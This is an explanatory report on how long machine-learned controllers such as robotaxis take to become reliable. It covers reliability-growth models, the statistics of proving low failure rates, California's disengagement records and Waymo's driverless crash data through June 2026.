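# How long newly deployed machine-learned control systems take to become reliable

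## What reliability means for a learned controller, and how it is measured

A learned controller chooses actions for a machine or process, and its behaviour comes wholly or partly from training on data. Some learned controllers drive robotaxis, others set the cooling in data centres or chemical plants, and AI agents run commands on live computer systems. A new controller usually fails less often over time because engineers find faults in use and correct them. Reliability engineers call this fall in the failure rate reliability growth, and they have studied it since at least the 1960s, first on aircraft equipment and later on software. How long the growth takes depends on how much the system is used and how well its makers revise the software. It also depends on operational readiness, meaning whether the staff, procedures, monitoring and incident response needed to run the system are in place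 and working.

### Learned and hand-written controllers

An automated car can have both a learned controller and a hand-written one. The driving core, which controls when the car pulls out at a junction, is trained. Engineers choose the data, the network and the training objective, but the resulting numerical weights determine what the car does, and no line of code states the rule. The safe-stop subsystem only has to stop the car when something has gone wrong, so engineers can write it as explicit instructions, such as to brake at a set rate if the monitor reports a particular fault.

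*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that conventional verification works on the safe-stop subsystem if it avoids machine learning, because an engineer can check each instruction against a written requirement. Despite intense research, nobody can yet prove the design of the learned core correct, so the case for its safety depends far more on observing it in operation. The safe-stop subsystem is an example of a fallback controller, which is a simpler, conventional controller or a human operator that takes over when the learned one goes outside its limits.

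Hand-written software has some of the same problems. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, observe that software fails when particular, non-obvious combinations of events trigger design faults. A bridge that holds forty tonnes will also hold thirty, but software that handles one input correctly may still fail on another. Zhao and colleagues judge that machine learning can make the probability of failure even harder to estimate.

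### Failure, exposure and operating domain

A failure rate is the number of failures of a stated kind divided by exposure, the amount of use over which they were counted. For a car, the natural unit of exposure is the mile. For AI agents, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, propose task-hours or tool calls, which are requests an agent sends to other software. They argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions and documented evidence, and that the evidence holds only while those conditions stay materially the same. An average score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, measures what a system can do but does not settle any of these points. By their definition, an agent behaves reliably if it notices a gap in its reasoning and hands the task to a person, and fails if it reaches the right result through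 an unauthorised action.

Failure rates differ by orders of magnitude depending on which kind of failure is counted. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, uses American figures for 2013 to calculate 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. Correcting for the many crashes that go unreported raises the injury figure to about 103 and the crash figure to about 382. These are national averages. A stricter human benchmark adjusts the crash rate of human drivers to the same places and road types as the automated fleet.

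Between 2009 and 2015, Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and had 11 crashes, seven of them too minor to require a report to the motor-vehicle authority. Two crashes involved an injury and none involved a death. The crash rate therefore depends on which crashes are counted. It was 8.5 per million miles for all crashes, 3.1 for reportable crashes and 1.5 for crashes with an injury. These data give no useful estimate of the rate of fatal crashes.

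Road tests usually have a safety driver, a trained person who watches the automation from inside the vehicle and can take over. Developers count disengagements, which are exits from automated driving that the driver or the system may start. Disengagements are common enough to give a rate early on, but that rate doesn't measure crashes. Crash counts from these tests are also distorted, because an alert safety driver prevents crashes that the automation alone would have had. Driverless miles, which the robotaxi company Waymo calls rider-only miles, remove this distortion because no human driver is in the vehicle. Zhao and colleagues accept projections of the disengagement trend for planning but not for safety decisions.

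A rate also applies only to a particular operating domain, meaning the places, speeds, weather and tasks in which the controller is allowed to work. Littlewood and Strigini note that the reliability of the same computer operating system differs greatly between sites, and that in 1993 nobody could measure the "stress" of an environment well enough to convert a result from one environment to another. In an example from the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study of American defence testing, engineers test a system in the cold and fix several faults. When they then test it in the heat, its measured reliability drops, although it has fewer faults than when they began. A robotaxi's measured reliability may drop in the same way when it moves from dry suburban streets to a snowy city centre.

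### Three dates

People who ask when a controller became reliable may have any of three dates in mind. The demonstration date is the day the system first does its task in front of observers. A successful demonstration is weak evidence of a low failure rate, because a car that fails on one trip in ten will still complete ten trips in a row about a third of the time. The target date is the day the true failure rate drops to the level its developers or regulators want. Nobody can observe that date directly, because the true rate can only be estimated. The proof date is the day the system has been used enough to show that it has met the target.

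Littlewood and Strigini's argument centres on the gap between target date and proof date. They wrote that even if good engineering achieved an extremely low failure rate, the engineers would not know it until the product had been through a very great deal of operational use. The gap can be months or a few years for crashes of all kinds, and longer than the product stays in use for deaths. Saying that a controller "took three years to become reliable" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies which date and which kind of failure they mean.

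### Why the bathtub curve does not carry over

Hardware engineers often plot a product's failure rate against its age as a bathtub curve. The rate starts high and falls as units with manufacturing defects break and leave use, stays flat through a long middle period of random failures, and rises again as parts wear out. Many electronic products follow this curve, but not all do.

Software lacks the mechanisms that make hardware's failure rate fall early and rise late. The early fall happens largely because weak units fail and leave a better population behind, even if nobody changes the design. Copies of a software release are identical, so there are no weak units to lose, and code does not wear out. As the National Research Council explains, a given element of code responds identically each time a given operation calls on it, and the randomness lies in when those operations occur. (A generative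 model that samples its output adds further randomness.) If neither a program nor its surroundings change, its failure rate should therefore stay roughly constant, though the car's brakes and sensors still age.

A software system's failure rate changes when the software is revised or used in new conditions. Pan and colleagues count retraining as repair, like replacing a part, and hold that evidence gathered on one version may no longer apply when the model, its data or its tools change. The failure rate over time then looks more like a series of uneven steps, up or down, than a bathtub curve.

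The steps have three causes. First, engineers correct faults, which lowers the rate. On American roads, a correction sometimes comes with a software recall, a formal notice to the road-safety regulator that software has a safety defect. An update usually fixes the defect. Second, revisions bring regressions, which are faults that a new version introduces or brings back. This risk applies directly to Waymo's fixes for school buses and freeway work zones. Third, operators widen the domain, so the controller meets conditions its earlier record did not cover.

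### How much a clean record can prove

The simplest proof of a low failure rate is a long run without a failure, and the mathematics is short. Let F be the probability of failure in any one mile, and assume that it stays constant and that each mile is independent of the others. The chance of getting through one mile safely is 1 − F, and the chance of getting through n miles is (1 − F)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set that chance at 5%:

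(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0, and for small F the natural logarithm of 1 − F is very nearly −F, so n ≈ 3/F. After n miles without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n per mile.

Kalra and Paddock applied this to deaths. For a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, F is 0.0000000109, and the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. They imagined a fleet of 100 cars, larger than any they knew of at the time, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. It would cover about 21.9 million miles a year and take 12.5 years to drive the required distance.

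The 95% confidence level means that if the true rate were above the limit, a clean record of that length would turn up at most 5% of the time, as Zhao and colleagues explain. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit. That claim would require a judgment, made before the test, of how good the system was likely to be.

If one death occurs during the test, the same assumptions require about 4.7 divided by F, or some 435 million miles. Since real fleets do have accidents, Kalra and Paddock treated the distance for a clean record as a lower bound and went on to two harder tasks: measuring the failure rate to within 20%, and showing that it is 20% lower than that of human drivers. The distances, with the time the same 100 cars would need, were as follows.

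| What the test must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures, at 95% confidence | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Rate known to within 20%, at 95% confidence | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
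| Rate 20% better than the human one, at 95% confidence and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

Smaller advantages take more driving to establish. If the cars improved on the human death rate by 5% instead of 20%, the distance in the bottom row would rise to 215 billion miles, which would take the 100 cars nearly 10,000 years. Kalra and Paddock thought even these figures were optimistic, because the calculations treat the human rate as fixed and exactly known. That rate had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

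The years in the table assume a fleet of 100 vehicles, and a fleet ten times as large would need a tenth of the time. The table also assumes a constant failure rate, which is harder to justify because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, developers update their vehicles and move them to new environments while the miles accumulate. If an assessor restarts the count with every release, no single version may ever reach 275 million miles. Continuing the count across releases assumes that no update made the vehicle less reliable. Zhao and colleagues partly defend this practice, arguing that if a fixed, conventional safety subsystem catches most of the learned core's errors, the whole vehicle's failure rate might stay roughly constant as the core changes. They call this a first approximation, and when a component is thoroughly retrained or the vehicles move to another country, they use separate failure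 rates for before and after the change.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by another route, more than twenty years before Kalra and Paddock. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion about a program should expect after watching it run for a time t₀ without failure. Under their assumptions, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

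When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so after a thousand failure-free hours there is an even chance of another thousand. The standard for civil airliners at the time was fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the observer would need to have seen a billion already, which would take a single machine about 114,000 years.

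An observer who starts with good reasons for confidence can claim more, and much of the 1993 paper examines where such reasons could come from. A developer's track record helps less than one might expect. If a method has succeeded on all n past projects and the observer had no earlier view of it, the expected probability of success on the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, that is 11/12, which leaves a one in twelve chance that the next product misses its target. Running two independently written versions in parallel also helps less than it would if their failures were independent, because an input that makes one version fail tends to be hard and is more likely to make the other fail too. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that when a program requires a median time to failure of a million hours and has had only a thousand hours of testing, the observer must more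 or less believe in the million hours from the start.

They advised designing the software's surroundings so that no one has to depend on it being so reliable. Under British nuclear guidance of the period, designers could not claim a failure probability lower than one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, so they had to add separate protection. Fallback controllers for learned systems are based on the same reasoning.

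In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on the argument and denied that they had ever set a numerical limit. They said the limit depends on the system and on the evidence that people can collect about it. Cheaper computing had by then made very long simulated tests feasible, but the value of those tests depends on whether the simulator and the program that judges its results can be trusted. That matters a good deal for automated driving, where by 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven about 20 million on the road. Zhao and colleagues also see room for progress where a vehicle's design gives strong grounds for confidence before road testing. Their method takes a limited prior statement, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below some level, and works out the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with it. They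 still expect some targets to remain too high to verify in practice.

### How fast a failure rate falls

The clean-record calculation concerns the proof date. To estimate the target date, engineers need a model of how the failure rate changes as they fix faults, and the most widely used is the power law:

N(t) = λt^β

Here N(t) is the expected number of failures by the time cumulative exposure reaches t, λ sets the scale, and β describes the trend. The failure rate is the slope of that curve, λβt^(β−1). The system is improving if β is below 1, has a constant failure rate if β equals 1, and is getting worse if β is above 1. The model goes back to J. T. Duane, who found in 1964 that cumulative failures of aircraft accessories, plotted against cumulative test time on log-log axes, tended to fall on a straight line. L. H. Crow later gave the model a statistical basis.

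If β = 0.6, the failure rate varies as t^(−0.4), so cutting it tenfold requires t to grow by a factor of 10^(1/0.4) = 10^2.5, or about 316. That takes two and a half years if cumulative exposure grows tenfold every year, and more than eight years if it only doubles every year.

How far the result depends on β shows in the range met in practice. According to NIST's *Power law (Duane) model*, a page in the engineering handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the quantity 1 − β typically lies between 0.3 and 0.6 in industrial improvement tests. (NIST uses the letter β for that quantity, which invites confusion.)

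| β | Growth in cumulative exposure for a tenfold lower failure rate | Years if exposure grows tenfold a year | Years if exposure doubles each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 46 times | 1.7 | 5.5 |
| 0.6 | 316 times | 2.5 | 8.3 |
| 0.7 | 2,154 times | 3.3 | 11.1 |

The formula uses accumulated exposure rather than calendar time, so the number of years a controller needs to become reliable depends heavily on fleet size. Suppose a controller with β = 0.6 has driven one million miles and now fails ten times per million miles. It would reach one failure per million miles at about 316 million miles. At the pace Kalra and Paddock assumed, a hundred cars would need more than 14 years to cover the remaining distance, a thousand cars about 17 months, and ten thousand less than two months. A single industrial plant has no fleet to pool, so it accumulates only one hour of exposure per hour.

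The calculation is not believable for the largest fleets, because engineers have to diagnose each failure, change the software and check the change. With ten thousand cars on the road, the speed of that work would probably limit how quickly reliability improved. In the National Research Council's account of defence testing, which allows for this lag, failures near the end of a test phase leave too little time for redesign before the next phase.

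The controller also fails many times while it improves. In the example, it would have failed about 17 times in its first million miles and about 527 times by the end, so the tenfold improvement comes with about 510 further failures. A developer can tolerate that many harmless errors if a safety driver catches them, but no one would accept that many deaths for the controller to learn. A fall in the death rate therefore has to come mainly from correcting milder and more frequent failures, which assumes that they share causes with the fatal ones.

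Test data from conventional software give the power law some support. Littlewood and Strigini reported on a command-and-control system whose estimated mean time to failure was 289 hours after 6,380 hours of testing and 1,054 hours after 74,364. Testing time had increased by a factor of 11.7 and mean time to failure by a factor of 3.65. A power law through those two points has a β of about 0.47, well inside NIST's range. Reliability grew more slowly than testing time because faults differ in how often they cause failures. Engineers find and remove the frequent ones early, and each of the rare ones that remain takes longer to find and improves reliability less when removed. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. On 10,000 machines in continuous use, such a fault would appear about every six months.

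Estimates from short records are loose all the same. NIST works through a test with ten failures in 1,500 hours and arrives at a mean time between failures of 310 hours at the end, with an 80% interval from 158 to 549. The model also treats improvement as smooth, while real fixes arrive in steps, and it presumes that improvement work continues. Once that work stops, as NIST's *NHPP power law* makes explicit, the failure rate stays where it was. (The initials stand for non-homogeneous Poisson process, a random process whose rate varies over time.)

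The most serious weakness is that the power law with β below 1 predicts a failure rate that keeps falling towards zero as exposure grows. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that the reliability of some large systems levels off, at a point where the next fix is as likely to reduce it as to improve it. Most growth models assume perfect fixes or average out the effects of bad ones. Littlewood and Strigini thought this unacceptable for a safety-critical system, because nothing limits how much harm a single bad fix can do. They saw no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the revised software for a long time without the fix causing a failure.

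## California's road tests: what the record of human takeovers shows

Companies rarely publish failure data from their own tests. California has required them to do so since 2014, under a programme that lets them test automated cars on public roads with a safety driver. By July 2020, 62 companies held permits, and their reports had become the main public evidence on how driving software matures. Arizona, where Waymo was moving much of its testing by the end of 2017, did not require companies to disclose disengagements or accidents.

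*Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) describes California's reporting rules as of 2020. Companies had to report any collision within 10 days and send the state's Department of Motor Vehicles a yearly list of disengagements. The list had to include every disengagement in which the technology failed or the driver had to take over for the car to operate safely, with the car, date, place and cause. Companies also reported how many miles each car drove in automated mode each month, so outsiders could calculate disengagements per mile. Companies were still filing yearly reports for 2023, and Jäger, Krolo and Jäger (2025) used them to study Waymo's later fleet in *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers*.

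The reports did not give the fleet's mileage at the moment of each disengagement, so every analyst had to rely on an assumption to work out how far the cars had driven between one disengagement and the next.

### Forecasting the next takeover

In *Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events*, Merkel (2018) tested whether reliability models built for conventional software would fit the cars' disengagement records. He analysed the two fleets that had driven enough, Waymo and General Motors' Cruise. Waymo had covered more than 1.4 million miles in California since 2014, and Cruise about 141,000 since 2015. None of the other 18 companies that reported for 2017 had reached 10,000 miles.

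He compared two growth models. The Musa–Okumoto model assumes that each failure found lowers the failure rate by the same fraction. If τ is the distance driven, λ₀ the starting rate and θ the strength of that effect, the expected number of failures so far is

μ(τ) = (1/θ) ln(1 + λ₀θτ)

The Musa–Okumoto curve is steepest at the start and keeps flattening. The Gompertz model, μ(τ) = a·k^(b^τ), gives an S-shaped curve in which failures accumulate slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, approaching a maximum total of a. An S-shape makes sense when testers find few faults at first and get better at it, but Merkel saw no sign of that pattern in the road tests. The Musa–Okumoto curve missed the cumulative count by about 2.5 disengagements on average for each company, while the Gompertz curve missed by 5.7 for Waymo and 7.6 for Cruise.

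Merkel then fitted the models to the first two-thirds of the months and compared their forecasts with the rest. The fitting program could not find a plausible Gompertz curve. The Musa–Okumoto forecast was somewhat low for Waymo and somewhat high for Cruise, which Merkel considered surprisingly good. But this test is fairly easy to pass, because a running total changes little from month to month and a smooth curve will usually stay near it for a while. The uncertainty bands for Cruise were also wide.

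*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied a tougher test. The researchers took 51 months of Waymo reports, with 528 disengagements, and placed the events at random within each month to get a distance between each disengagement and the next. They repeated this step to check that the results did not depend on the random placement. After every disengagement, a program fitted eight growth models to the data up to that point and forecast the distance to the next one. This produced hundreds of forecasts per model, which the researchers could compare with the distances that followed.

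Zhao and colleagues scored the forecasts in two ways, the first of which was calibration. If a model is well calibrated, the actual distance falls below its forecast median half the time, below its 90th percentile nine times in ten, and so on. Most of the models forecast distances that were consistently too long or too short. They then used each model's past errors to correct its next forecast. For example, if 70% of the distances had fallen below a model's median, they would lower its next median. This removed most of the bias from most models, but made the Musa–Okumoto model, the best calibrated to begin with, slightly worse.

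The second score compared models in pairs. For each new disengagement, the researchers divided one model's probability density for the observed distance by the other's, and multiplied these ratios as the record grew. A product that keeps rising favours the first model. From about the 400th disengagement, four recalibrated models gave roughly similar predictions and did better than a fifth, whose predictions were more optimistic. The four models' predicted median distance to Waymo's next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles.

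The forecast that matters for safety is the one made just after the latest software update, and that update may have broken the trend. Even a model with this sort of record will keep giving optimistic forecasts until the next failure arrives early, so Zhao and colleagues would use the models only to plan tests.

### Four companies over two years

From December 2017 the reports gave the exact date of each disengagement, so Hong and colleagues could follow individual cars from four companies through November 2019. In their model, a car's expected rate of disengagements on a given day is a baseline rate for the whole fleet multiplied by the miles the car drove that day. They fitted the baseline with three standard growth curves and with a flexible curve that could bend wherever needed to fit the data. They found almost no sign that some cars were more prone to disengage than others, as one would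 expect if all the cars in a fleet run the same software.

In 2026 Pan and colleagues reanalysed the same files more simply. For each company they modelled the expected number of disengagements in month t as

miles driven in the month × e^(α + βt)

where α sets the level and β is the monthly trend. If β is negative, the rate halves every ln 2/(−β) months. For Cruise, β was −0.072, which gives 0.693/0.072, or 9.6 months. The table shows both analyses, with halving times and 95% ranges worked out from the published coefficients and standard errors.

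| Company | Miles | Disengagements | Disengagements per 1,000 miles | Rate at start and end, from Hong and colleagues' fitted curves | Monthly trend β, from Pan and colleagues | Halving time (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2.71 million | 224 | 0.083 | 0.1 to 0.05 | −0.021 | 33 months (13 months to no improvement) |
| Cruise | 1.28 million | 154 | 0.120 | 0.2 to 0.05 | −0.072 | 9.6 months (7 to 14) |
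| Pony AI | 191,000 | 43 | 0.225 | 10 to 0.1 | −0.146 | 4.7 months (3 to 11) |
| Zoox | 98,000 | 58 | 0.593 | constant at 0.6 | +0.008 | none found |

Waymo had the most disengagements and the lowest rate, so a ranking by raw counts would put the companies in the wrong order.

Cruise's improvement is the best supported of the four. Pony AI's looks larger, with a hundredfold fall in Hong and colleagues' curve, but its starting rate of 10 disengagements per thousand miles is based on very little driving. Every disengagement in its first 200 days came from two cars, which were driving about 10 miles a day.

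Hong and colleagues found that Waymo's disengagement rate declined, whereas Pan and colleagues could not distinguish the trend from zero and thought it best to keep monitoring. One reason for the difference is that Waymo's disengagements were clustered. The monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would if each event were independent, and allowing for that raised the standard error from 0.011 to 0.016. The shape of the curve probably matters too, because a single trend line averages rises and falls. Hong and colleagues' fitted values imply that the rate rose from about 0.08 to 0.09 disengagements per thousand miles over the first eight months, then fell to a little under 0.06. The overall rate is consistent across studies. If the distances between disengagements follow an exponential distribution, a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles corresponds to 0.09 to 0.10 disengagements per thousand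 miles.

The finding of no growth for Zoox mostly reflects how little Zoox drove. The 95% range for its trend runs from a rate that halves in 19 months to one that doubles in 13 months.

By the end of the two years, Cruise was having about one disengagement per 20,000 miles. If that rate had kept halving every 9.6 months, it would have reached one per million miles in another four and a half years.

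### Why the improvement slows

The two models that Merkel compared lead to different predictions about whether the pace of improvement will hold. Late in a Gompertz curve, each halving of the failure rate takes the same amount of testing. Late in a Musa–Okumoto curve, the failure rate is roughly inversely proportional to the total amount of testing, so each halving takes twice as much testing as the one before. Musa–Okumoto fitted Merkel's data better. For the later two years, Hong and colleagues found that Gompertz was the best fit among the standard models for both Waymo and Cruise, though the margin at Waymo was negligible. These records are too short for curve fitting to establish which pattern will hold a few years on.

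Research on software faults suggests that improvement slows over time. In the classic study, *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), Edward Adams of IBM estimated how often individual faults in the company's products caused failures for customers. His data indicated that about a third of the faults would cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of running. A fault that causes a failure every five years adds as much to the failure rate as a thousand of these, so most of the improvement comes from fixing the few frequent faults, which testing finds early.

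Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield, specialists in software safety, derived a worst-case bound from this in 1996. Suppose a program starts with N faults and engineers remove each one perfectly the first time it causes a failure. A fault that causes failures at rate λ remains after exposure T with probability e^(−λT), so its expected contribution to the failure rate is λe^(−λT). This is small both for frequent faults, which engineers have almost certainly removed by then, and for very rare faults, which hardly ever cause a failure. The table shows the contribution of a single fault after a million miles of testing.

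| The fault causes a failure once every | Chance that it is still there | Expected contribution, in failures per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 miles | 0.005% | 0.0005 |
| 1 million miles | 37% | 0.37 |
| 10 million miles | 90% | 0.09 |
| 100 million miles | 99% | 0.01 |

The worst possible fault is one that strikes on average once in exactly the distance already driven. It contributes 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. If all N faults were of this worst kind, the expected failure rate would be

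N/(eT)

and no other mixture of faults can exceed that. With 100 faults and a million miles, the bound is about 37 failures per million miles, or one every 27,000 miles. After ten million miles it is 3.7 per million. To guarantee a rate as low as the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, the same program would need about 3.4 billion miles of testing.

The bound halves each time exposure doubles. A real program usually starts well below the bound, so it can improve more slowly than the bound falls for a long time without crossing it, as in the power-law examples with β = 0.6.

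The bound's assumptions are hard to meet, especially for a learned controller. Testing has to resemble later use, someone has to notice every failure, and no correction may add a new fault. Engineers also have to estimate N. For hand-written code, they can do this from the program's length and the fault densities of earlier projects. A neural network has no comparable list of separate faults, and retraining it to handle one junction may change what it does at another. The bound is therefore much more useful as an explanation of the slowdown than as a guarantee for an automated car.

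Some evidence suggests that different kinds of failure improve at different speeds. Jäger and colleagues examined Waymo cars that entered service in San Francisco between April 2019 and November 2022 and drove with safety drivers. In the group that started between December 2020 and November 2021, disengagements that Waymo attributed to software discrepancies rose at first, then dropped markedly after about six months. A power law fitted this pattern badly. The rate of disengagements caused by perception failures, in which a camera, lidar or radar did not detect objects accurately, was nearly constant after about the first 100 days and increased in cars with more than 18,000 miles.

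For these curves, Jäger and colleagues counted time from the day each car entered service. But a new car with current software starts with everything the fleet has already learned, so the car's age is a poor measure of how much driving its software has learned from. The researchers also had no record of which version each car ran, so they had to assume that the whole group received the same updates at the same time.

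### Whether old miles count for new software

Version numbers matter even more for proving a low failure rate, because an assessor must decide how much the miles driven on one release count as evidence about the next.

Zhao and colleagues addressed this in 2020 with conservative Bayesian inference, their method for drawing the most pessimistic conclusion that a limited prior belief allows. It is easiest to follow first for a car whose software does not change. An assessor is 90% confident, before road testing begins, that the car meets an engineering goal of 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles, a hundredth of the human rate. The assessor has no view on how the other 10% should be spread over worse rates. If no deaths occur, the most pessimistic choice is to put all of it right at the human rate, because a bad car that barely misses the requirement is the hardest to expose by driving. After n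 miles without a death, the odds that the car is at least as good as a human driver are at least

(0.9/0.1) × e^((p − ε)n)

where p is the human death rate per mile and ε is the engineering goal. For 95% confidence, the odds must reach 19 to 1. They start at 9 to 1, so the driving has to multiply them by only 2.11, which takes 69 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's method needs 275 million for the same target. An assessor who begins with 10% confidence in the goal starts at odds of 1 to 9, and then the driving has to multiply them by 171, which takes 476 million miles.

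The saving comes entirely from the prior belief, so the argument is only as good as the evidence for that 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from a simple, separately verified safety subsystem. They concede that nobody yet knows how to support beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from automated cars. After one death, the method would also require 3.88 billion miles to show a rate below 4.12 deaths per billion miles, against 1.15 billion for a standard Bayesian calculation that treats all failure rates as equally likely beforehand. Once a death has occurred, the method pessimistically assumes that a car meeting the goal would almost never have killed anyone, so the death is strong evidence that this car does not meet it.

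For an update, the assessor adds a second belief, which is how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to establish that it is as safe as a human driver. To support the same claim, the new version would need to drive the following further miles without a death.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed on the new version |
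|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

Old miles count in full only if the assessor is certain that the update did no harm. If the assessor is only 80% sure, the new version needs 170 million miles, more than twice what the old version needed with no earlier miles to count. The requirement is higher because the assessor's 90% confidence in the engineering goal applied to the old version. It extends to the new version only to the degree that the assessor believes the new version is no worse, and a 20% doubt about that is large.

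A very long clean record on the old version can even lower confidence in the new one. The old version may have been almost perfect, and the update may have made it worse. A spotless record on the old version makes this possibility relatively more likely, and only miles driven on the new version can provide evidence against it.

Developers update often, so small doubts about each update add up. If each of ten successive updates has an independent 99% chance of being no worse than the version before, the chance that none of them made the car worse is about 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest regression tests, simulation before release and limits on retraining as ways to raise confidence in each update. They doubt that anyone can yet show that a learned system improves with every update, and think that showing this may prove infeasible. California's reports can't be used to check, because they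 identified cars and dates but not software versions.

### What the count of takeovers leaves out

The fitted trends depend on the safety drivers as well as on the software. A nervous driver may take over when nothing is wrong, or because the ride is uncomfortable. Another may miss a danger that passes by luck, so no takeover is recorded. Zhao and colleagues add that better software probably makes safety drivers trust it more and watch it less closely. Part of any fall in the disengagement rate could therefore come from drivers becoming slower to step in.

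Francesca Favarò and colleagues, whose work Merkel discusses, found that Waymo's accidents per mile driven stayed level up to 2017 while disengagements became much rarer. Merkel cautions against reading this as a lack of progress, since other road users cause many of the collisions and safety drivers prevent others. His explanation is reasonable, but it means neither count measured how the software would drive on its own.

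Companies had discretion over what they reported, because a takeover counted only if a failure or safety required it, and in doubtful cases the company decided whether it did. The published descriptions were too brief for Merkel to separate necessary takeovers from precautionary ones, so he included them all. He warned regulators against making approval depend on a particular disengagement rate, because companies might then tell drivers not to intervene in marginal situations.

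The test conditions also changed. Merkel expected companies to start on easy roads and move to harder ones, which would hide improvement. He also expected them to return to the place where a fault had occurred after fixing it, which could raise or lower the rate. Waymo also found faults in simulation, on a private track and in Arizona, and presumably applied the fixes to its Californian cars, so its Californian mileage understates the work behind each improvement. Hong and colleagues had no data on speed or type of road. Zoox's disengagement rate was seven times Waymo's, but Zoox was testing in downtown San Francisco, and the files don't show how much of the difference was due to the streets.

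Cruise had the clearest improvement in the record. Pan and colleagues estimate that its disengagement rate fell by more than four-fifths in two years. In October 2023, nearly four years after that data ended, California suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver, partly because of how the company had dealt with the authorities after a crash.

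## Waymo's crash record without a driver, 2020 to 2026

California's takeover reports mostly describe cars that had a safety driver on board. The fullest record for cars with nobody at the wheel comes from Waymo, which publishes both its crashes and its driverless miles. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver and had about a fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That proportion has changed little since the first few million miles.

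Waymo began as a Google project in 2009. Its first public driverless service opened in Phoenix in 2020, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. San Francisco followed in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin, on a limited scale, in 2024. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 and about half a million across all cities in 2022. The yearly total rose to 9.1 million in 2023 and 40 million in 2024. More than four-fifths of the recorded miles were driven in the following 18 months.

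Before a new version carries passengers without a driver, Waymo tests it against acceptance criteria for the vehicle, its driving behaviour and the operation around it. The company also writes a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Staff break down the possible hazards, set a criterion for each and check the evidence against it. In collision-avoidance tests, they compare the car with a model of an unimpaired human who is looking at the hazard, a stricter standard than the average driver. Waymo also simulated fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo's public summary gives no numerical pass marks, so readers can't tell from it how low a failure rate the company required on the first day.

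### Successive safety reports

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies, under its Standing General Order, to report crashes that happen while automation is on or within 30 seconds of its use. Waymo divides its reported crashes by its driverless miles and compares the result with a human benchmark for surface streets, based on police records and traffic counts from the same counties. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

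The comparison counts crashed vehicles rather than collisions for both Waymo and human drivers. A collision between two human-driven cars adds two vehicles to the human count, but a collision between a Waymo and a human-driven car adds only one to Waymo's. In 2022, American police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the lower figure would overstate its crash rate relative to human drivers by about 70%.

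The first peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers by Waymo's researchers covered 7.1 million miles, a distance the fleet reached in 2023. It found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes, according to Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). A second paper, covering 56.7 million miles, split the crashes into 11 types and found the largest reduction at intersections. By September 2025 the company's online safety hub covered 127 million miles, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). Waymo's December 2025 update covered four cities, and the company added Atlanta in March 2026.

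| Data to | Driverless miles | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | Serious or fatal injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 0.71 | 3.90 | 82% | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| March 2026 | 220.6 million | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 0.01 | 0.21 |
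| Added between December and June | 100.6 million | about 0.61 | about 3.56 | about 83% | 0 | about 0.20 |

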